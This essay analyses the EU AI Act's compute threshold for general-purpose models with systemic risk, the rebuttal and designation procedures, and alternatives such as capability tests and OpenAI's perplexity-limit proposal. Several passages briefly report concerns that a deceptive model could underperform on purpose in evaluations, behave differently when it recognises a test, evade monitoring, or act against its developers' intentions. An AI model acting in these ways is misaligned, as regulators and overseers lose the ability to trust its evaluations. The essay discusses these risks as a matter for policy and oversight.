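Defenders of compute thresholds can fairly reply to the argument from efficiency that better training methods are usually available to developers of large models as well as small ones. If a method makes every operation 6.7 times as productive, a run of 10^26 operations still has a hundred times the effective compute of a run of 10^24, and compute still indicates which model is likely to be stronger. The gains may even be greater for the largest runs. In an invented example from Davidson, mixture-of-experts models are 1.1 times as efficient as dense ones at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25, so adopting them would more than triple the larger run's lead.

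Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, says that "frontier language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute." This is no longer reliably true. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model released half a year earlier, because OpenAI was getting more from reinforcement learning at the time.

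The evidence from 2026 is more favourable to those who defend compute as a proxy. OpenAI's pretraining loss is falling again, and the company says a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. According to Raschka, a model gains its knowledge in pretraining, and later training only makes that knowledge accessible. If that is right, the period in which OpenAI progressed without better pretraining may have been temporary.

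A first filter also doesn't need to rank the most capable models correctly. Every published estimate puts GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 far above 10^25 operations, so the law treats them alike. Heim and Koessler propose using compute only as this kind of filter. They regard thresholds as one tool among many and think it misguided to argue over whether capability thresholds are better, since these can supplement compute thresholds.

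Their defence is weaker for distillation and specialised models, where the gains go mainly to small models, and it doesn't account for DeepSeek-R1. It also supports a different rule from the one in force. If the most capable models come from the largest training runs of their day, a regulator should watch whichever runs are largest now. The current limit of 10^25 operations identifies those runs less well each year unless the Commission raises it.

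## How the law corrects the proxy, and what could be measured instead

Exceeding 10^25 operations starts a procedure in which the provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class. The European Commission can also correct the threshold's errors by adding models that used less compute to the class or by changing the threshold.

### Notification and rebuttal

Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for the class, or of learning that a planned model will meet it. The two weeks can therefore start months before the model exists.

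Under Article 52(2), the provider may submit arguments with its notification that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. The provider carries the burden of proof. If the arguments are not sufficiently substantiated, the Commission must reject them under Article 52(3), and nothing in Article 52 suspends the provider's duties while the Commission decides.

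Article 52 doesn't list the evidence a provider can use. Because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, the most direct argument against classification is that the model is much less capable than the most advanced ones. This is harder to support if the provider notifies before training ends, because it then has only forecasts from smaller models instead of test results, and those forecasts are least reliable for abilities the smaller models lack.

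The procedure also gives a provider that wants to leave the class a reason to seek low benchmark scores, whereas developers normally want high ones. Heim and Koessler point out that proving a model lacks an ability is hard, and that a company could make its model underperform on purpose, or a deceptive model could underperform on its own. The Commission therefore has good reason to run its own tests before it accepts a rebuttal.

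Outsiders may never hear of a successful challenge to a model's classification, because Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not a list of models it has released from that class.

### Designation below the threshold

Article 52(4) lets the Commission designate a model as one with systemic risk whatever its training compute. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support the enforcement of the Act. Annex XIII lists what it has to consider:

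- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or signs of it such as the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- the model's reach among businesses;
- the number of registered end users.

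The annex contains a second presumption, based on reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. This threshold is low, at fewer than one in a thousand of the Union's businesses, but meeting it establishes only one criterion, and the Commission still has to make a decision. Counting registered users also works better for services with customer accounts than for models that anyone can download, because the developer of a downloadable model may have no registered users even if many companies run it.

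The annex covers several of the cases that a compute total misses. Benchmark results would show the capabilities of a distilled model or one that reinforcement learning has greatly improved, and the mention of biological sequences suggests that specialised models are covered too, if they count as general-purpose at all. The legal standard is less clear. Article 51(1)(b) requires "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to high-impact capabilities, and Heim and Koessler find the meaning of this unclear. If impact alone were enough, the Commission could designate a mediocre model with a huge number of users, but the definition of systemic risk refers to high-impact capabilities.

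A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation once six months have passed, but must give new, detailed and objective reasons. As worded, Article 52(5) gives this right only for models that the Commission itself designated. It does not mention models that entered the class through their training compute and have since fallen far behind the most capable models.

### Two models near the threshold

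Suppose one company uses 8 × 10^24 operations to train a model that matches the leading models on benchmarks, and another uses 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model that does not.

The first company should start by checking its compute estimate. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent, and if this one is 30 percent too low, the true total is 8 × 10^24 / 0.7, or about 1.14 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. If the estimate is right, the presumption does not apply, but the company may still have to notify the Commission. Article 52(1) bases the duty to notify on high-impact capabilities themselves, and compute is only one way to establish them. On a literal reading, a company that knows its model matches the most advanced ones must therefore notify the Commission even if its compute is below the threshold.

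The company will probably reply that benchmarks cover a narrow range of tasks and that its model is weaker elsewhere. The Commission then has to notice the model, gather evidence under Annex XIII and designate it. Until it does, the company is unlikely to carry out the evaluations and risk assessments that Article 55 requires. The presumption could also apply later, if further training, such as a long round of reinforcement learning, added just over 2 × 10^24 operations and brought the total above 10^25.

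Even if the second company's estimate is 30 percent too high, the true total is about 1.5 × 10^25, which is still above the threshold. The company has to notify the Commission and comply with Article 55, but it can attach its poor benchmark results to the notification as a rebuttal.

That rebuttal's success depends on how the phrase "most advanced" is read. Hacker and Holweg prefer a standard that stays near the level of 2024, and a model trained in 2026 with 2 × 10^25 operations could well meet it. Heim and Koessler read the definition as referring to whichever models lead at a given time, because legislators would have named a date if they had meant a fixed one. On their reading the company has a strong case, but so would many other companies, since GovAI's forecast implies that most newly covered models will have been trained with far less compute than the largest models of their day.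 If all of those models could leave the class, the exception in Article 52(2) would apply to most newly covered models.

The threshold therefore mainly determines whether the provider or the Commission has to act first. If a model is above it, the duties apply until the provider persuades the Commission to lift them, while a provider below it that does not come forward has little to do until the Commission examines its model.

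### Which way to move the threshold

Under Article 51(3), the Commission has to keep the threshold in line with progress in algorithms and hardware. It does this by delegated act, a kind of regulation that it adopts itself. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and can extend that period by another three. The threshold has stayed at 10^25 since the Act entered into force.

It isn't clear whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold. Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, which is a reason to lower it. But they also let more companies reach that ability, so a lower threshold would burden start-ups and universities and give the regulator more models to supervise. Heim and Koessler add that the threshold should fall at most as fast as training efficiency improves, because a model of the same ability becomes less dangerous if defenders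 gain more from AI than attackers do, or if society gets better at coping with attacks and failures.

Heim and Koessler suspect that the reference to hardware efficiency in Article 51(3) rests on a misunderstanding. Cheaper chips let more companies afford to train a model with 10^25 operations, but they do not change what such a model can do. That may justify a higher threshold for practical reasons, but the regulator then accepts more risk. They also criticise the article for leaving out what researchers have learned about which models are dangerous and how well society has adapted, both of which they consider more important.

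To keep the threshold at the level of ability that 10^25 operations produced in December 2023, the Commission would have to lower it to about 1.5 × 10^24 by December 2026, even at the slow efficiency gain of 1.9-fold per year that Patel and Han measured. Heim and Koessler mention another possible rule, which would automatically keep the threshold ten times below the largest training run. If the largest runs now take 3.5 to 5 × 10^27 operations, as past growth suggests, that rule would set the threshold at 3.5 × 10^26 or higher. The two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 200.

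A disclosure in December 2026 counts against the second rule. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). A threshold of 3.5 × 10^26 would have missed all of those models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training. A commenter there adds that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10^26.

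McCandlish said that since June Anthropic had recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, because 10^26 alone could overlook capable models. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than it affects most competitors, since he believes Anthropic's training is more efficient. That claim flatters the company, and outsiders can't check it. Still, the disclosure is a good argument for leaving the European threshold roughly where it is. Raising it to keep pace with the largest training runs would exempt some of the best models along with many ordinary ones.

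### The case for compute as a first filter

In their defence of compute thresholds, Heim and Koessler argue that the easier a measure is to take, the less closely it tends to track risk. They conclude that a crude measure should trigger only light duties that a regulator can later lift, and that burdensome or irreversible decisions need a better measure. Regulators should therefore use training compute to select models for closer examination, and use the results to decide which safeguards those models need.

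Other laws work this way. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and only then carries out a fuller ecological risk assessment. The European Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks, without presuming that every such platform does harm.

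Compute suits this role for several reasons. It is a single number that a developer can work out with little effort, whereas data quality has many dimensions and benchmarks soon become outdated. Developers can estimate it before training, which lets them secure their computers against theft before the model exists. A cloud company that rents out the chips could confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design or its training data. And because compute costs money, a high threshold rarely affects small companies and universities.

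Heim and Koessler also consider compute a hard measure to evade, because a developer that used less of it with the same methods would get a weaker model, which would usually be less dangerous.

The advantage of measuring compute early has held up best, because a model's abilities cannot be tested before it is trained. The argument that outsiders can check compute remains largely theoretical. No regime with a compute threshold has an independent technical way to verify the totals, and several of the largest developers run their own data centres, so no cloud company could confirm their figures.

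Compute thresholds are hard to evade only while methods stay the same. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a highly capable model below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model runs. Distillation is another way under the European rules, which do not count the compute used to train the teacher model towards the student's total.

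Even so, a filter is worth having if it catches enough of the dangerous models without imposing too great a burden. The main concern is the dangerous models it misses, which can be caught only under Annex XIII.

### Whether the Act uses compute this way

Heim and Koessler judged in 2024 that the EU AI Act mostly uses compute as an initial filter to select models for closer scrutiny. Notification and incident reports give the regulator an overview, while model evaluations and risk assessments examine the models more closely. The ability to rebut the presumption also fits this approach, because a provider can use evaluation results to show that the duties are unnecessary.

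Article 55 also requires providers to mitigate systemic risks and protect the model against cyberattack, so a count of training operations seems to determine whether a provider must adopt safeguards. Heim and Koessler proposed that the codes of practice, which were still to come, should base the necessary safeguards on the results of evaluations.

The Code of Practice of 2025 largely bases a provider's obligations on what its model can do. Signatories define levels of systemic risk by a model's capabilities, then decide whether the risk at a given level is acceptable and which measures it calls for. The security commitment exempts a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. For providers that follow the Code, training compute therefore determines whether they have to examine a model, but much of what they must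 do about it depends on its capabilities.

The Act departs from the filter argument by counting compute used after pretraining as well as during it. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, partly because developers fine-tune the same model many times and would have to recalculate the total for each version. To allow for later improvements, they would lower the threshold, perhaps by a factor of ten. That advice made sense when fine-tuning took about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining. Now that some developers use comparable amounts of compute for reinforcement learning and pretraining, the Act's cumulative count looks like the better choice.

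### Other things a regulator could measure

Heim and Koessler gave a first ranking of eleven possible measures in 2024. The first four rows follow their ratings. "Capability tests" covers both benchmarks and direct tests for dangerous abilities. They did not rate inference compute or a developer's spending and revenue, and the entries for those are rough judgements.

| Measure | Link to risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evasion | When known | Outside checks |
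|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Before training | High |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | Before release | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | Usually after release | Medium |
| Perplexity (loss) | Medium to high | Medium to high | High | Before release | Medium |
| Spending or revenue | Low to medium | High | Medium to high | Before training | High |
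| Inference compute | Medium | Low | Low | In use | Low |

**Benchmark scores** are close to what Article 3(64) defines, since they compare models with each other. But they are easy to manipulate, because companies can choose which tests to report and small changes in the wording of a question can change a score considerably. The text of Heim and Koessler's paper calls the evaluation of capabilities "very challenging", which is a harsher judgement than the paper's ratings.

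Direct tests for dangerous abilities, such as simulated attacks on a company network, come closer to measuring the harms that legislators feared. They take more work than measuring compute, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently. Heim and Koessler doubted in 2024 that regulators had the expertise to run them. The joint British and American examination of Kimi K3 shows that some governments now do, but they can't test every model released this way, so they need a simpler measure to decide which models to test first.

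**The number of users** is a good guide to the risk of accidents, and to some extent of misuse, because a flaw in a popular model affects more people. It is a poor guide to the danger of a model that thieves steal before release, or one that a single group of attackers runs on its own computers. Heim and Koessler suggest combining the number of users with training compute, so that the law covers both the most capable models and the most widely used ones.

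**Spending and revenue** are measured for the whole company, and a regulator can check them in audited accounts. California's law already uses a revenue threshold alongside its compute threshold. Total research spending would include things that a compute total leaves out, such as failed experiments, data and the training of teacher models. But a regulator couldn't use it to tell a company's strongest model from a minor one, such as a spam filter, and a small company with an efficient method would fall below the threshold. These figures are better for deciding which companies can afford expensive duties than for finding dangerous models.

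Measuring **inference compute** would address one of the largest gaps in the current rules. Ansari finds that neither the European nor the American thresholds cover it. A threshold for it would be hard to set, though, because the amount used depends on each user and each question. Inference also consists of countless small requests, rather than one large job by one known customer as in training, and monitoring those requests affects users' privacy.

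Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models, and found that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products. They work against users of low or medium skill when the company running the model cooperates. None is adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that runs the model itself. Once people can download a model, controls at a cloud provider don't affect those who run it at home.

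Another candidate is effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations for better algorithms by estimating how many operations an older method would have needed for the same result. This would remove much of the problem of ageing thresholds if researchers could agree on the adjustment, but they can't yet. If algorithms become between 1.9 and 6 times as efficient each year, 10^25 operations in December 2026 would be equivalent to between 7 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^27 operations in December 2023. Heim and Koessler consider the idea promising, but advise against using it in regulation for now.

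### The proposal to use perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed perplexity as a common measure for the industry. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 0.90 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.46, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among roughly two and a half equally likely tokens.

Pachocki suggested on 22 November that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had met a specific milestone for understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may surpass people in intelligence, with proof of sufficient safeguards before each further step. Downes (2026), in a comment with the same title,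 dismissed the plan as a fancy way of having no limits at all, because the limits would change over time.

Perplexity has a clear advantage over training compute because if a company trains an equally good base model with a third of the operations, the compute total falls but the perplexity stays the same. Mowshowitz quotes a reaction that perplexity is a much better basis than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

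Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 paper on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan finds loss useful in research for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The first is that it doesn't register what reinforcement learning adds. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index:

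| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

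Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among downloadable reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. If that holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The real effect could be smaller, because companies would probably put more effort into post-training once pretraining was restricted.

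Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily manipulate the number. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), he argues that a developer could change its training method, at almost no cost, to make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model could be very capable without ever using the letter Z. If it gave every token containing a Z a probability of zero, its perplexity would be infinite on any test text containing a Z, because the negative logarithm of a probability grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

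An auditor would notice that at once, but much smaller distortions would be enough. Suppose a developer trains a model to give one token in a hundred only a tenth of the probability it would otherwise assign. The average loss rises by ln(10)/100, or 0.023, about as much as OpenAI's loss fell in a whole year before February 2026. A little further training could later undo the change. Heim and Koessler rated loss as hard to evade in 2024, when developers had no reason to make it look worse, but a legal limit based on loss would give them a reason.

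Kaplan's third objection is that companies barred from improving pretraining will do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this kind of training, and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues share this worry, because unused methods would accumulate, and a company that broke the agreement or a thief who stole the methods could then catch up very quickly.

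They still support the proposal, arguing that a temporary delay would give more time for safety work and that an imperfect standard could be improved once it existed. Kaplan does not reject limits either. He would track loss along with how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies to check the figures, since many of these models are never released. This would be more informative than any single number, but it would bring back the difficulties of capability tests, including models that recognise when they are being tested.

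The first objection matters less for the AI Act than for a limit on the whole industry. If loss gives a lower bound on capability, a low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, even though a high loss is no evidence that it isn't. A legal presumption needs only the evidence from a low loss. The Commission could presume high-impact capabilities below a certain loss, as it now does above 10^25 operations, and use Annex XIII for models like o3 that gained their abilities later.

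Loss would first have to be measured on the same text for every model. OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own data, so only the shapes of their loss curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think that a third party could create a shared test set fairly easily. The test set would have to stay secret so that nobody could train on it, and loss would have to be calculated per character because companies split text into tokens differently. The Commission could then use loss to decide which models below 10^25 operations to examine. It would still need the compute estimate to learn of a large training run in advance, because a model's loss can't be measured before training begins.
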